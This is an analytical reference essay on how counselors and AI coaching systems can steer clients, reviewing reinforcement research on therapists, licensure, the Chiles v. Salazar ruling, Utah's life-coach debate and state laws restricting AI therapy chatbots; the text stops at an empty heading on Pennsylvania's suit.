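# Professional safeguards in counseling and their equivalents for AI coaching

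## Directive influence in counseling and coaching

Counseling is professional help with emotional, behavioral or relationship problems, mostly through conversation. Here the term includes psychotherapy, because much the same rules apply to both. Coaching is help with goals and habits, such as exercising more or sleeping better. Coaches do not claim to treat disorders and usually need no license. An AI coach is a conversational AI system that a company or clinic offers to people who want to change their habits, feelings or behavior. Licensed counselors answer to supervisors, licensing boards and courts for their work, while the companies behind most AI coaching products answer to few such bodies.

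In an ordinary exchange with an AI coach, a woman whose goal is to walk every evening might type that she has skipped three days and feels useless. The software sends her message to a language model, along with the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far and perhaps some stored notes about her goal. The model's reply might acknowledge her disappointment, praise her for checking in, ask what got in the way and suggest walking for ten minutes instead of forty. When she answers, the software repeats the process.

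That reply steers her in a particular direction, though nobody would call it persuasion. The praise presents checking in as good. The question leads her to look for obstacles rather than consider whether she wants to walk at all, and the smaller target keeps the original plan in place.

Directive influence is anything a helper says or does that moves a client toward a goal, belief or choice the helper favors, openly or not. The definition includes unintended influence because human helpers often don't know what they are encouraging. This matters more for software, which "favors" something only in the sense that its training and instructions tilt its replies that way, whether or not anyone at the company chose that tilt.

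### Advice, attention and the choice of goal

Open advice is the easiest form of directive influence to recognize. If a counselor tells a client to call his sister, the client knows this is a recommendation and can refuse it or ask for reasons.

Selective attention is harder to spot. The helper responds more warmly, or at greater length, to some of the client's statements than to others, and the client gradually says more of the things that get that response. The third form is choosing the goal. If a man comes in unhappy about his marriage, someone has to decide whether the work is about saving it, leaving it or living with it. Whoever decides shapes the rest of the work, including which of his remarks count as progress.

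A counselor's selective attention can steer a client without either of them noticing. The client feels listened to, and the counselor feels more interested at some moments than at others, without intending this as a technique. Neither could point to a particular sentence that steered the client.

In the 1950s and 1960s, experimenters found that even murmurs of approval could systematically shift the content and form of what people said. Eelen, Depreeuw and Van Den Bergh (2018), in *The Therapist as Conditioned Stimulus*, a translation of a 1989 chapter, look back on these "hm-hm" experiments, some of which took place in the laboratory and others in something closer to a conversation. Although they write as behavior therapists and have good reason to welcome the result, they call the research somewhat naive in hindsight. The experimenters had decided beforehand that a given murmur was a reward,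 regardless of who murmured, to whom and in what setting. B. F. Skinner, whose theory of learning the experimenters were applying, counted something as a reinforcer only if it made the behavior before it more frequent. By that definition, a murmur may well be a reinforcer when it comes from a trusted therapist but not when it comes from a stranger.

Carl Rogers's therapy was a hard test for this idea. From about 1940, Rogers, an American psychologist, developed an approach built on rapport and acceptance, which he still called "non-directive therapy" in *Significant Aspects of Client-Centered Therapy* (1946). He should have been the counselor least likely to reward some statements over others. He and his colleagues were also the first to study audio recordings of therapy sessions, so outsiders could check whether he did.

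In 1966 the psychologist Charles Truax analyzed recordings of Rogers's sessions and found that the therapist's warmth rose and fell with what the client said. According to Andrés-López, Estal-Muñoz and colleagues (2024), in *Aproximación al Estudio del Reforzamiento Verbal en Psicoterapia*, Rogers was reinforcing client behavior that served the therapy, although his theory explained change differently. They propose that therapists of every school reinforce client behavior, whether or not they mean to. Rogers seems to have granted at least part of this, since a Macmillan psychology textbook reports his concession that no one can be totally nondirective.

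The proposal is broad but rests on the sessions of one therapist, Rogers, and the measurements may also be flawed. Truax also devised a scale for rating a therapist's empathy from recordings. Rennie, Burke and Toukmanian describe critics' argument that raters using it responded partly to the counselor's style of communication, which was not part of the scale's definition of empathy. If the ratings of Rogers have the same flaw, some of the apparent variation in his warmth may be variation in how he communicated.

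Analysis of recordings also cannot fully establish the direction of cause and effect. Suppose a client's insightful remarks draw warmth from the therapist and become more common over a year of treatment. The warmth may have taught the client to talk that way, or the client may have been improving for other reasons and the therapist responded warmly to the improvement. To separate the two, someone would have to vary the warmth on purpose, as the hm-hm experimenters did with their murmurs, and the setting would then no longer be ordinary therapy.

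Andrés-López and her colleagues examined the matter in more detail than researchers of Truax's generation usually could. They took 60 complete recorded sessions from 16 adult cases, treated by six behavior therapists at a private practice in Madrid, and coded every remark by therapist and client. They also graded approval by strength, from a flat "good" to an "excellent" said with feeling, judged against each therapist's usual tone. Approving remarks made up on average about 11 percent of what the therapists said in assessment sessions and about 16 percent in the later part of treatment, though the differences between phases were not statistically significant. The more reliable finding was that when a client said something the researchers had classed as "pro-therapeutic", the therapist tended to express approval in the next remark.

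That is good evidence that these therapists responded selectively, but weaker evidence that they influenced their clients, because approving a statement does not show that the client later said more of the same. The coding manual defines an approving remark as one that makes the preceding behavior more likely, so anyone who codes a remark as approving has already assumed the effect. Behavior therapists also reinforce on purpose, so a sample of six from one practice cannot show whether therapists who try not to reinforce do so anyway.

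In the study, clients' reports of achievement, well-being and following instructions counted as pro-therapeutic, and so did explicit agreement with what the therapist had said. Disagreement counted as "anti-therapeutic", along with failure and distress. This is a defensible way to study how behavior therapy works, but it is a serious problem for studying how therapists steer clients, because a client with good grounds for disputing the therapist's account is put in the same class as one in distress. Anyone who scores an AI coach's conversations for "progress" could likewise mistake compliance for progress.

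Clients also influence their therapists by teaching them what to say. Eelen and colleagues recall the cartoon in which one laboratory rat boasts to another that it has trained the researcher to give it food whenever it presses the lever. Even so, they hold that the therapist has to direct the process, in the sense of knowing where it is supposed to go.

### Do clients come to share their helpers' values?

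Selective attention might affect what a client thinks matters as well as how the client talks. A 1955 study of clients' values by the psychologist Rosenthal was among the earliest research on value convergence, the movement of a client's values toward the therapist's during treatment. Later researchers also studied similarity itself and found some evidence that clients and therapists with similar values form a better working alliance, meaning the bond between them and their agreement on what they are doing.

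Convergence between a client's values and a therapist's does not by itself show that the therapist influenced the client, because a before-and-after comparison cannot identify what caused the change. Clients who dislike a therapist's outlook may leave, so that those who complete the second questionnaire resemble the therapist more than the original group did. A person in crisis may hold unusual views that become more ordinary as the crisis passes, which will look like convergence if the therapist's values are ordinary. When therapists also rate their clients' improvement, they may judge clients to be healthier because those clients have come to think as they do.

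The idea may still be right, but a finding of convergence does not by itself show that the therapist caused it. Real convergence would not always be harmful, either. A client may learn from her counselor to place more weight on honesty or on her own safety, and be glad of it.

### When steering is a problem

Clients often ask for direction. For example, a man who is afraid of flying and has a wedding to attend abroad wants somebody to push him. The standard treatment for a phobia is largely to have people approach what they fear, so a counselor has to steer him in order to treat him.

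This kind of steering can be quite open. *Good job!* examines internet-based cognitive behavior therapy for adolescents with depression, in which clients work through exercises and therapists write to them. The researchers collected 49 messages, nearly 14,000 words, from five complete treatments and sorted the ways therapists encouraged, affirmed and personally addressed their clients. They chose treatments of active clients whose depression scores had fallen by at least six points, so the analysis shows what praise looks like in treatments that went well but cannot show that the praise helped. The young people had entered a program of exercises, and encouragement to do them is about what one would expect.

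Eelen and colleagues go further and defend some concealment. They argue that a therapist should discuss the objective with the client but should not make the method too transparent, much as an experimenter does not fully explain the independent variable to a participant. They accept that this is a kind of manipulation and doubt that any therapist can avoid it. In their view, a therapist who can justify a move by saying "I'm doing this to …" is manipulating, and one who could never give such a reason would be a poor therapist. They ask the reader to imagine a client-centered therapist announcing that he will now reflect the client's experience in the hope of taking her deeper into it.

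The argument is effective against the claim that some therapies do not steer clients, but less effective as a case for secrecy. A counselor can outline a method at the start and answer questions about it later without announcing every step. The comparison with an experiment is also somewhat weak, because experimenters normally owe participants an explanation afterward, and therapy changes the client's own life.

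Steering is a concern when it is hidden, unwanted, self-serving or hard to contest. A client cannot weigh influence she doesn't know about. A woman who came for help with insomnia may not want her sessions to turn week after week to her decision not to have children. A counselor paid by the hour has a reason to find that the client needs more hours, and a company that sells subscriptions has a reason to reward daily use. A client may have no way to contest the steering because there is no record, or nobody to take the record to. These problems can occur separately, since advice given openly may still be unwelcome, and a counselor's selective warmth may move a client toward her own goal without either person noticing.

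One line in a developer's instructions can slant every conversation an AI coach has, whereas a human counselor's blind spots affect only her own clients. AI can also be persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI systems instructed to persuade shifted political attitudes more than elite debaters did and were over three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations.

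### Six safeguards and four questions

The counseling professions have six main safeguards that might bear on directive influence. Under licensure, a state allows only people who have met its requirements to use a professional title or perform certain activities, and it can revoke their licenses. In clinical supervision, a senior practitioner regularly reviews a counselor's cases and can guide or correct the work. In fidelity coding, raters score recorded sessions against a manual to check whether the counselor delivered a method as intended. For example, the MITI is used to score motivational interviewing, in which the counselor draws out a client's own reasons for change. Duties to refer require counselors to direct clients elsewhere for help they are not competent to give. Boundary rules restrict second relationships between counselor and client, such as business or sexual ones, and an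 accompanying rule bars counselors from imposing their own values. Complaint procedures let clients take grievances to a licensing board or a court, which can impose penalties.

Whether a safeguard improves clients' results is a separate question from whether it limits how much counselors steer them. A client may recover even though the counselor chose every goal, or may fail to improve with a counselor who took care not to choose any. Four questions help keep the focus on steering.

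A counselor's own summary is not enough for an outsider to detect selective attention, because the counselor may not have noticed doing it. AI coaches have a potential advantage because a text conversation can leave a complete transcript, but someone outside the conversation still has to read it.

Session review can miss steering if the standard does not address it. Even with a full recording, a reviewer may check only for warmth, danger, or whether the counselor covered the week's exercises. A session can pass all of these checks while the counselor quietly decides the client's goals for her.

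A safeguard can help the current client only if someone can act in time. An investigation that finishes two years after treatment ends may protect future clients, but it comes too late for the client who complained. With an AI coach, acting in time might mean acting before the next message.

A counselor can accept criticism and still work in the old way, and only a review of later sessions would reveal this. For an AI coach, the developer has to change the model, its instructions or the software around it, and then test whether the replies have changed.

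## Licensure of counselors

In the United States, each state decides who may practice as a counselor, mainly by granting licenses. No state adopted a counselor-licensing bill until 1976, according to the history that the U.S. Supreme Court cited in *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026). The case came from Colorado, whose license is fairly typical.

### Getting and keeping a license

To become a licensed counselor in Colorado, a person first earns a master's degree in counseling or a closely related field. She then sees clients under a supervisor for about 2,000 hours over at least two years, and passes a national counseling examination and a test on the state's mental health law. She must renew the license every two years, which requires about 40 hours of continuing education.

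Under title protection, only people who hold the license may call themselves licensed professional counselors. The state also reserves certain activities, known as the scope of practice, for license holders, so someone who treats clients for depression without a license may be breaking the law whatever title they use. Anyone who thinks a counselor has broken the rules can complain to a licensing board, which may review the case and impose a fine, probation or the loss of the license.

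Most licensing checks happen before a counselor practices independently. The degree and examination show that she once knew what good practice looks like, but not whether, ten years later, she brightens whenever clients talk about leaving their husbands. Renewal doesn't help much, since she can complete 40 hours of courses without anyone reviewing one of her sessions.

The supervised hours are more promising, because a supervisor who observes a trainee may notice her steering clients. According to CLEAR's *Utah*, a notice from an association of licensing officials, Utah legislators considered a bill to require more client hours and more direct observation before full licensure. But the required observation normally ends once she is licensed.

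States also attach rules of conduct to the license, and some of these come closer to addressing how counselors steer clients. Colorado forbids counselors to exercise undue influence on a client and requires therapy to meet the standard of care, meaning the standards of practice that professional associations generally recognize. Georgia requires reasonable efforts to promote a client's welfare, autonomy and best interests. Arizona requires a treatment plan that specifies goals and methods, which may help clients see the goals and object to them.

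These rules depend on somebody noticing a breach. "Undue influence" brings to mind a counselor who talks a client into a loan or a change of will. The phrase hardly covers selective attention, and a client who never notices it can't complain about it. Licensure adds a penalty for breaches that are discovered.

### Does training make a difference?

Licensure might still be worth having if it improved clients' results. The nearest evidence comes from studies that compare trained therapists with paraprofessionals, people such as volunteers or students who deliver counseling after a short course. Reviewers have pooled these comparisons since the late 1970s and have usually found a small difference in how much clients improve, often close to zero.

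This result raises doubts about requiring a master's degree and two further years of supervised work, but it is weaker than it looks. Researchers typically selected the paraprofessionals, taught them a defined method and had professionals supervise them, so the studies do not show what would happen if anyone could open a practice. Many of the treatments were short and dealt with fairly specific problems, and the "professionals" in some comparisons were still in training.

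The studies also test training, which is only one part of licensure. The other part, the power to keep people out of the profession and remove them later, is hard to test in a trial. Economists have studied this power in other occupations by comparing places with stricter and looser rules, and they have found higher prices more consistently than better quality. It is unclear how far these findings apply to counseling, where poor service can be harder to notice than a bad haircut. For example, a client whose counselor has quietly chosen her goals may feel well served.

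These licensing requirements do not measure how much a counselor steers clients. The recordings that revealed selective approval came from highly trained therapists, including Carl Rogers, so training evidently does not remove it. Training might even make a therapist better at steering, since a skilled practitioner knows which remarks are worth encouraging.

### *Chiles v. Salazar*

Colorado went further than a general rule about undue influence and in 2019 forbade licensed mental health professionals to practice "conversion therapy" with minors. The statute defines this as any practice or treatment that attempts to change a person's sexual orientation or gender identity, including efforts to change behavior or gender expression or to reduce same-sex attraction. Legislators expressly allowed counselors to offer acceptance and support for a young person's "identity exploration" and to assist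 someone undergoing gender transition. Violators risked suspension, loss of their license or a fine of up to $5,000, according to CBS News in *Supreme Court rules against Colorado's conversion therapy ban on First Amendment grounds*.

This was a rule against steering clients in one direction. It applied even when the client had asked to go there.

Kaley Chiles, a licensed counselor in Colorado Springs, sued before the state had disciplined her. In her complaint, she says that she starts with no predetermined goals and asks clients for theirs. Some of her young clients are content with their sexual orientation and want help with family or social life, while others want to reduce unwanted attractions. She uses only talk. She did not object to Colorado's ban on physical techniques, such as electric shocks, and asked only for an injunction to stop the state from applying the law to her conversations.

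A counselor's description of her own neutrality is hard to assess from outside. A fourteen-year-old boy who asks to become heterosexual has a goal, but he may have got it from his parents or his church. A counselor makes a choice whether she adopts the goal without asking where it came from or treats it as a symptom of shame.

The lower courts sided with Colorado. They reasoned that the state was regulating a treatment, which is professional conduct, and that the burden on speech was incidental. On that view, the law had to pass only rational-basis review, which requires a rational connection to a legitimate state interest.

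On March 31, 2026, the Supreme Court reversed, 8 to 1. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the majority, held that the law, as applied to Chiles's talk therapy, regulated speech based on viewpoint, and that the lower courts should have examined it much more rigorously. The usual test for such laws is strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. It requires the state to prove that a restriction is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest.

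Gorsuch reasoned that all Chiles does with clients is speak, and that calling her words a "treatment" does not turn them into conduct. He compared her with Paul Cohen, whom California prosecuted for disturbing the peace because he wore a jacket with an obscene anti-draft slogan in a courthouse. That offense may usually involve conduct, but Cohen's only "conduct" was the message. Gorsuch also reasoned that Colorado had favored one viewpoint, because its statute lets a counselor help a gay teenager accept his orientation but not help him try to change it.

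The counselor's license did not reduce the protection for her speech. In a 2018 case about crisis pregnancy centers, the Court had already refused to treat "professional speech" as a separate category with weaker protection, and Gorsuch followed that decision. He accepted that a state may sometimes burden speech while regulating something else. For example, a city can enforce a ban on outdoor fires against a man who burns a flag, because the ban is aimed at the fire and applies whatever he is protesting. Colorado, by contrast, regulated the counselor's speech based on what she was trying to bring about by talking.

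His most effective argument is historical. In 1952 the American Psychiatric Association listed homosexuality as a mental disorder. If a state may forbid whatever the profession considers substandard care, a legislature at that time could have forbidden counselors to tell gay clients that nothing was wrong with them. Anyone who wants the state to prevent harmful steering has to consider that the state, and the profession advising it, may be wrong about what is harmful.

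Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, agreed that Colorado had favored one view and added that a law forbidding counselors to affirm a minor's sexual orientation would fail for the same reason. She wrote that a law restricting what counselors talk about without favoring a view would raise "a different and more difficult question." She thought courts might reasonably relax their scrutiny of such laws in doctors' and counselors' offices, where regulating care often means regulating speech, but she left the matter for another case.

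Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, the sole dissenter, thought the majority had overlooked the medical setting, since she considered talk therapy a medical treatment delivered through speech. She relied on a 1992 abortion case in which the Court let Pennsylvania require doctors to give patients certain information because the requirement was part of regulating medicine. In her view, the state's purpose is what matters, so a law that aims to regulate treatment and only incidentally restricts speech needs only ordinary review.

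Jackson also denied that a standard of care could be neutral. A state may forbid a doctor to encourage a patient's suicide or a dietitian to tell an anorexic patient to eat less, and nobody expects it to treat the opposite advice the same way. Patients come to a professional because they can't tell good treatment from bad themselves. Kagan answered that Jackson was failing to distinguish rules about a subject from rules that favor one view of it.

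Jackson's dissent contains the case's most concrete description of steering. Mathew Shurka, who underwent conversion therapy as a child, told the Court that therapists had attributed his homosexuality to childhood trauma or his parents' failings. They eventually decided his mother was the cause and told him to avoid speaking to her, and for three years he barely did. Jackson cited American Psychological Association findings that people who had undergone such therapy reported depression, guilt and suicidal thoughts, and that no empirical evidence showed that therapy in childhood changes adult sexual orientation. Some of that evidence is self-reported and cannot fully separate the effects of therapy from those of a hostile family, but the majority did not base its decision on doubts about the harm.

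Neither Jackson nor Gorsuch deals well with the other side's example. Jackson replies to the 1952 example that legislatures can change the law when the science changes, but that would have done little for clients in the meantime. She would also let courts look for a pretext when a law departs from medical consensus, but in 1952 the consensus itself was wrong. Gorsuch does not explain how a state could discipline a therapist who talks a client toward suicide. A rule allowing such discipline might well survive strict scrutiny. But a critic writing for SCOTUSblog points out that the Court did not assure Colorado that its law would survive, even though the evidence shows that the therapy it restricts is harmful.

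For a safeguard against steering, the important feature of Colorado's law may be that it restricted counselors from pushing clients in one direction but left them free to push in the other. A state could instead forbid counselors to press any client toward a sexual identity, or toward any important life choice that the client has not asked for help with. That rule would regulate the counselor's method and apply in both directions. It would have a fair chance of being upheld under the reasoning in Kagan's concurrence, and Jackson, who would have upheld even the existing law, would presumably accept it, which would bring its support to three of the nine justices.

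### What states can still require of counselors

The requirements for getting a license look safe, since the opinion does not affect the degree, the supervised hours or the examination. Chiles did not challenge the requirement to hold a license, and Gorsuch described licensing laws as traditionally dealing with the qualifications a person needs before practicing. He objected to the state going further and dictating a counselor's point of view. States may also continue to ban physical techniques.

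Malpractice suits also survive, and Gorsuch explained why they differ from Colorado's ban. A client who sues has to prove that the counselor breached a duty of care and that the breach injured her. These requirements leave some room for unpopular speech, he wrote, whereas Colorado could punish a counselor for expressing a view without showing that anyone was hurt. Malpractice law also sometimes lets a client consent to treatment outside the usual standard. It is fairly weak protection against steering, because a client whose values have slowly moved toward her counselor's may have no injury that a court would recognize.

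Rules on informed consent are more complicated. Gorsuch accepted laws that require doctors to explain a procedure and its risks, partly because operating without consent would be an assault, but that reason doesn't apply to a counselor who only talks. A state that wanted counselors to tell clients about their methods or their own commitments might do better to rely on the Court's more lenient treatment of rules that require businesses to disclose plain, uncontroversial facts. A statement that a counselor charges by the hour and uses motivational interviewing would probably qualify, but a statement about whether a therapy works might not.

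The ruling leaves the most doubt about the standard of care. Gorsuch wrote that a prevailing standard "cannot mark the outer boundary of what they may say tomorrow." Read broadly, that sentence would make it hard for a board to discipline a counselor for anything she says, unless the state can pass strict scrutiny. Jackson feared this result and listed the rules she thought were now at risk, including Colorado's ban on undue influence. Kagan replied that quite a few of those rules were viewpoint-neutral, which would place them in the category she had left open.

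The undue-influence rule ought to be one of the stronger candidates because it applies whether the counselor pushes a client toward religion or away from it. But a board applying it has to decide which influence was undue, and a counselor could argue that the board objected to her opinions. Bard (2026), a law professor writing in *Chiles v. Salazar*, sees the decision as a threat to states' ability to protect children from harm. The size of that threat depends on cases that courts have yet to decide.

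### After the ruling

The Court sent the case back for the lower courts to apply the stricter test, without striking down Colorado's law. Howe (2026), in *Supreme Court sides with therapist in challenge to Colorado's ban*, nevertheless read the opinion as a strong hint that the ban would fail.

No court has yet tested that in Chiles's case. *Judge approves injunction for Colorado Springs counselor after SCOTUS rules* (Colorado Politics, 2026) reports that the appeals court returned the case to the trial court on May 27. Judge Harris Hartz, who had dissented the first time, wanted the panel to rule for Chiles immediately. He wrote that after 20 months of publicity, any scientific evidence supporting Colorado would probably have come out. The trial judge then asked whether the parties could agree on an injunction, and they did. The injunction took effect on June 2 and bars the state from enforcing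 the law against Chiles's talk-only counseling until the trial court reaches a final judgment.

In the meantime, Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed a bill with a new definition of conversion therapy, effective July 1. The parties told the judge that they would negotiate over an injunction to fit the new definition.

Other challenges to conversion therapy bans have moved quickly. In early July the federal appeals court for the 8th Circuit cited *Chiles* in reviving a suit by two counselors against bans in Kansas City and Jackson County, Missouri (Gryboski, 2026, *Appeals court overturns ruling in favor of 'conversion therapy' ban*). A month later a federal court in Washington State reopened a therapist's challenge to that state's 2018 ban (Christianity Daily, 2026, *Washington Therapist's Case Against Counseling Ban Reopened After Supreme Court Decision*). *Christian Therapists Challenge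 Nebraska City's Conversion Therapy Ban Over Free Speech Rights* (Christianity Daily) reports that counselors have also sued Lincoln, Nebraska, over an ordinance that can carry up to six months in jail. The Missouri and Washington rulings did not settle whether a ban can survive strict scrutiny.

### Coaches and therapists who lose their licenses

At oral argument, Colorado conceded that life coaches and others without a license could lawfully give the advice that Chiles wanted to give, and Gorsuch used this gap in the ban against the state. Colorado also pointed out that Chiles could refer a client to such a person. A teenager could therefore hear the same advice from someone with no training and no oversight from a licensing board.

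The gap extends beyond conversion therapy. Anyone can call themselves a life coach without qualifications, as Deseret News (2025) noted in a report on Utah, where the debate about this has been most open. Companies mostly market AI coaches as coaching or wellness products too, though some states have begun to pass separate laws on AI therapy.

The Salt Lake Tribune (2024), working with ProPublica, investigated Utah therapists who lost their licenses and then worked as life coaches. For the clients of such a therapist, revocation may change little beyond the therapist's job title. The state's licensing division receives roughly one report a month about a life coach. Its head, Mark Steinagel, recalled a frustrated woman who told him that her coach had done her a lot of damage. His office often has to tell callers like her that it can do nothing, although it might have been able to act against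 a therapist. The low number of reports is weak evidence of how often coaches do harm, since people rarely complain to an office that has no power to help them.

A child abuse case prompted a Utah bill to make life coaches register with the state. Jodi Hildebrandt, a life coach who ran a business called Connexions Classroom, and her client Ruby Franke went to prison for abusing two of Franke's children. In 2024 Senator David Hinkins introduced *Life Coaching Requirements* (Utah Legislature, 2024), which would have let the licensing division revoke registrations and define unprofessional conduct (Deseret News, 2024). KSL NewsRadio reported that Franke's former husband, Kevin, wrote to the senators in support, arguing that coaches could offer the same services as licensed professionals without the responsibilities or the liability.

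The bill did not pass. Legislators referred the subject for study, and Utah's Office of Professional Licensure Review, or OPLR (2024), examined research on coaching, reviewed the coaches working in the state and surveyed licensed therapists. It found dozens of coaches advertising help with mental health problems, though the vast majority had neither the training nor the permission to work as therapists.

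In 2025 Utah widened its legal definition of mental health therapy but left coaching itself unlicensed. Senator Mike McKell's bill made the change so that the licensing division could more easily cite and fine coaches who treat mental health conditions. Deseret News reported that the bill was also meant to address coaches who practice conversion therapy, whom Colorado's ban did not cover. The law took effect that May, according to KSL's *New law aims to crack down on unlicensed life coaches*. It created an enforcement fund but set aside no money to hire more investigators immediately.

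This approach covers coaches who claim to treat trauma, but not those who stick to careers and relationships and strongly steer their clients' decisions, because steering isn't what distinguishes therapy from coaching. ProPublica found that no other state licenses life coaches either. Its report on the Utah law includes a more modest proposal, a public registry of complaints and disciplinary action against coaches. Clients could then at least find out whether a coach used to be a therapist and why they stopped practicing.

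*Chiles* may complicate Utah's approach. A rule that only qualified people may treat mental illness fits Gorsuch's account of what licensing is for, and it doesn't favor any viewpoint. But a coach who only talks to clients could make much the same argument as Chiles, particularly if the state seemed to pursue coaches for giving one kind of advice.

### Voluntary registers in the United Kingdom

British law regulates counselors roughly as little as American law regulates coaches. Anyone in the United Kingdom may use the title "counsellor" or "psychotherapist," though the law reserves some related titles, such as "clinical psychologist." Professional bodies provide some oversight. The British Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy, for instance, keeps a register of members who meet its training standards and accept its code of ethics. The Professional Standards Authority, a public body,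 accredits such registers.

Joining a professional association is voluntary, but many employers require it, and careful clients can check whether a counselor is a member. Counselors who want to work in a clinic therefore face much more pressure to join than those who practice privately and find clients online. An association can expel a counselor for pressing her beliefs on clients and publish the decision, but she can still see clients privately under the same title.

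## Licensing law applied to AI systems

Licensing laws are written for people, who can take an examination, answer a complaint and lose a license. Software can do none of these things, so a state has to apply its rules to the company that offers an AI coach or to the counselor who uses one. Some states forbid anyone to offer therapy unless a licensed person conducts it. Others don't restrict the service itself but forbid companies to present a chatbot as a licensed professional. Utah allows mental health chatbots if their suppliers meet certain conditions.

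### Illinois's ban on the service

Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* became law on August 1, 2025. It forbids any person or company to provide, advertise or offer therapy to the public in the state unless a licensed professional conducts it. The ban expressly includes therapy offered through "Internet-based artificial intelligence." Because the therapist must be a licensed human, a company cannot comply by adding a disclaimer or making its chatbot safer.

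The act defines therapy as services to diagnose, treat or improve someone's mental or behavioral health. The word "improve" makes the definition very broad, so an app that helps people drink less could qualify. The act exempts religious counseling, peer support, and self-help materials and educational resources that "do not purport to offer therapy or psychotherapy services."

The act also restricts licensed professionals. A counselor may use AI to schedule appointments, process bills and keep records. She may let it draft a treatment plan if she reviews and approves it. But she may not let it make therapeutic decisions on its own, detect clients' emotions or engage in "therapeutic communication" with them.

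The definition of therapeutic communication covers much of what the first section of this reference called directive influence. It includes reflecting a client's thoughts, offering reassurance, giving feedback meant to promote psychological growth, and working with clients to set or change their goals. A counselor in Illinois therefore can't let software choose goals with her client. She may still steer that choice herself, because the act restricts who may steer a client and doesn't address how much steering the client should receive.

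### Title rules

Tennessee law prohibits anyone who "develops or deploys" an AI system from advertising or representing to the public that it is, or can act as, a qualified mental health professional (LexBlog, 2026). Existing state law defines that term, which includes psychiatrists, psychologists, clinical social workers and professional counselors. The prohibition took effect on July 1, 2026, and people can sue under it. Companies may still sell Tennesseans a chatbot that discusses depression at length, as long as they don't make the prohibited claim.

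Senator Page Walley, the sponsor, told a committee that he wanted to make clear that only humans can act as mental health professionals. Senator Bo Watson objected that the phrase "develops or deploys" might separately cover developers. This matters for AI coaches because one company often trains the language model while another builds the coach. If the coach's builder advertises a "virtual psychologist," the model's developer has arguably made no representation. If, during a conversation, the model generates a statement that it is a psychologist, it is harder to decide which company made the claim, or whether a reply to one person is a representation "to the public."

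Other states have worded their rules to avoid some of this difficulty. California's AB 489, passed in 2025, applies to an AI product's "functionality" as well as its advertising, according to *SB 903* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a later bill. Colorado's 2026 law covers advertising, interfaces and outputs, so it clearly extends to what a chatbot tells a user. Oregon's narrower rule bars any "nonhuman entity" from using a nursing title, according to National Law Review's *‘Emilie’ Is Not a Psychiatrist* (2026).

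Rules on professional titles remove one source of hidden influence. People presumably give more weight to a suggestion they think comes from a psychologist, and a false title misleads them into doing so. But a chatbot that never mentions a title can still influence users by praising some of their plans and ignoring others.

### Utah's conditions

Utah's HB 452, which Governor Spencer Cox signed in March 2025, lets mental health chatbots talk to people directly. According to *U.S. states are all over the map on how to regulate AI* (Lopopolo, 2026), the law covers chatbots built for the kind of private conversation a person would have with a counselor, if a reasonable user would think the exchange was therapy. It does not cover scripted products, such as guided meditation apps, or bots that only direct people to a human therapist.

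The chatbot must disclose that it is AI before the first conversation, again after a week's absence, and whenever the user asks. The supplier may not sell users' messages or health details, and must follow rules on advertising within the conversation. A supplier that writes a thorough safety policy and files it with the state's consumer-protection division gains protection against claims that it practiced therapy without a license.

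Lopopolo remarks that Utah is relying on users to protect themselves once they know they are talking to a machine. Users can't easily protect themselves against steering, because a user who knows that her coach is software still doesn't know what it has been instructed to favor. The state can hold the supplier to its safety policy, but somebody would have to read actual conversations to find out whether the chatbot follows it.

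### How many states ban AI therapy?

In the latest count, *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, November 10, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. Two weeks earlier, *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026) listed six states with laws on the subject, including Utah but not Colorado or Maine.

The two lists differ partly because they count different things. Moen, who writes for an app company, included any statute aimed at AI therapy or mental health chatbots that he could read on an official source, even a permissive one like Utah's. Ruder lists bans, but includes Tennessee, which bans a claim rather than the service. The fullest comparison is National Law Review's *AI in Psychotherapy* (2026). Going by its descriptions, five states ban the service itself.

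| State | What the law does | Ruder's list | Moen's list | Bans the service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Requires a licensed professional to conduct therapy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Maine | Requires a qualified professional | Yes | No | Yes |
| Rhode Island | Requires a qualified professional | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vermont | Requires a qualified professional | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nevada | Forbids companies to make AI mental health chatbots available or to claim that AI can provide therapy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
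| Colorado | Forbids companies to present AI as a therapist; will stop health plans from paying for AI therapy | Yes | No | No |
| Tennessee | Forbids companies to present AI as a mental health professional | Yes | Yes | No |
| Utah | Allows the chatbots under conditions | No | Yes | No |

Even the number of title rules is uncertain. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots* reports that Idaho and Tennessee enacted such rules in the same week, but only Tennessee appears on Ruder's list. California also has a title rule, but neither list includes it.

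Much larger counts of state laws usually refer to laws on companion chatbots, which companies design for continuing, often emotional relationships with users. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports such laws in a dozen states. They mainly cover disclosure, the protection of minors and what a chatbot must do in a crisis, but they also commonly forbid false claims about licensed professional services.

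### California's vetoed bill

California nearly joined the states with bans, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 903 on September 30, 2026. The bill, by Senator Steve Padilla, would have prohibited companies from offering psychotherapy through AI chatbots and limited how far clinicians could rely on AI. The Assembly had passed it 74 to 1 and the Senate had given final approval 40 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026).

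Newsom vetoed the bill as too broad. He objected that it would restrict clinicians' tools, for instance by requiring clinicians to directly approve routine screening decisions, and he invited a narrower version. He might therefore accept a ban that applies only to companies selling chatbot therapy with no clinician involved. Padilla has promised to reintroduce the bill in the session that begins on December 7.

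A legislature can easily miss companies that use AI to provide psychotherapy. An earlier draft of the bill defined the "use of artificial intelligence" as help with administrative and supporting tasks, and then restricted that use. The Assembly committee noticed that this wording seemed to exempt anyone who handed psychotherapy over to AI, and the bill's author agreed to amend it.

The California Hospital Association and the California Medical Association argued that the state didn't need the ban because existing law already forbids anyone without a license to offer psychotherapy. But in a letter to the Federal Trade Commission in late 2024, the American Psychological Association had warned that chatbots might escape licensing laws because they are not human, though it argued that the same prohibitions ought to apply to them. Pennsylvania is now testing that argument in court.

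### Pennsylvania's suit against Character Technologies

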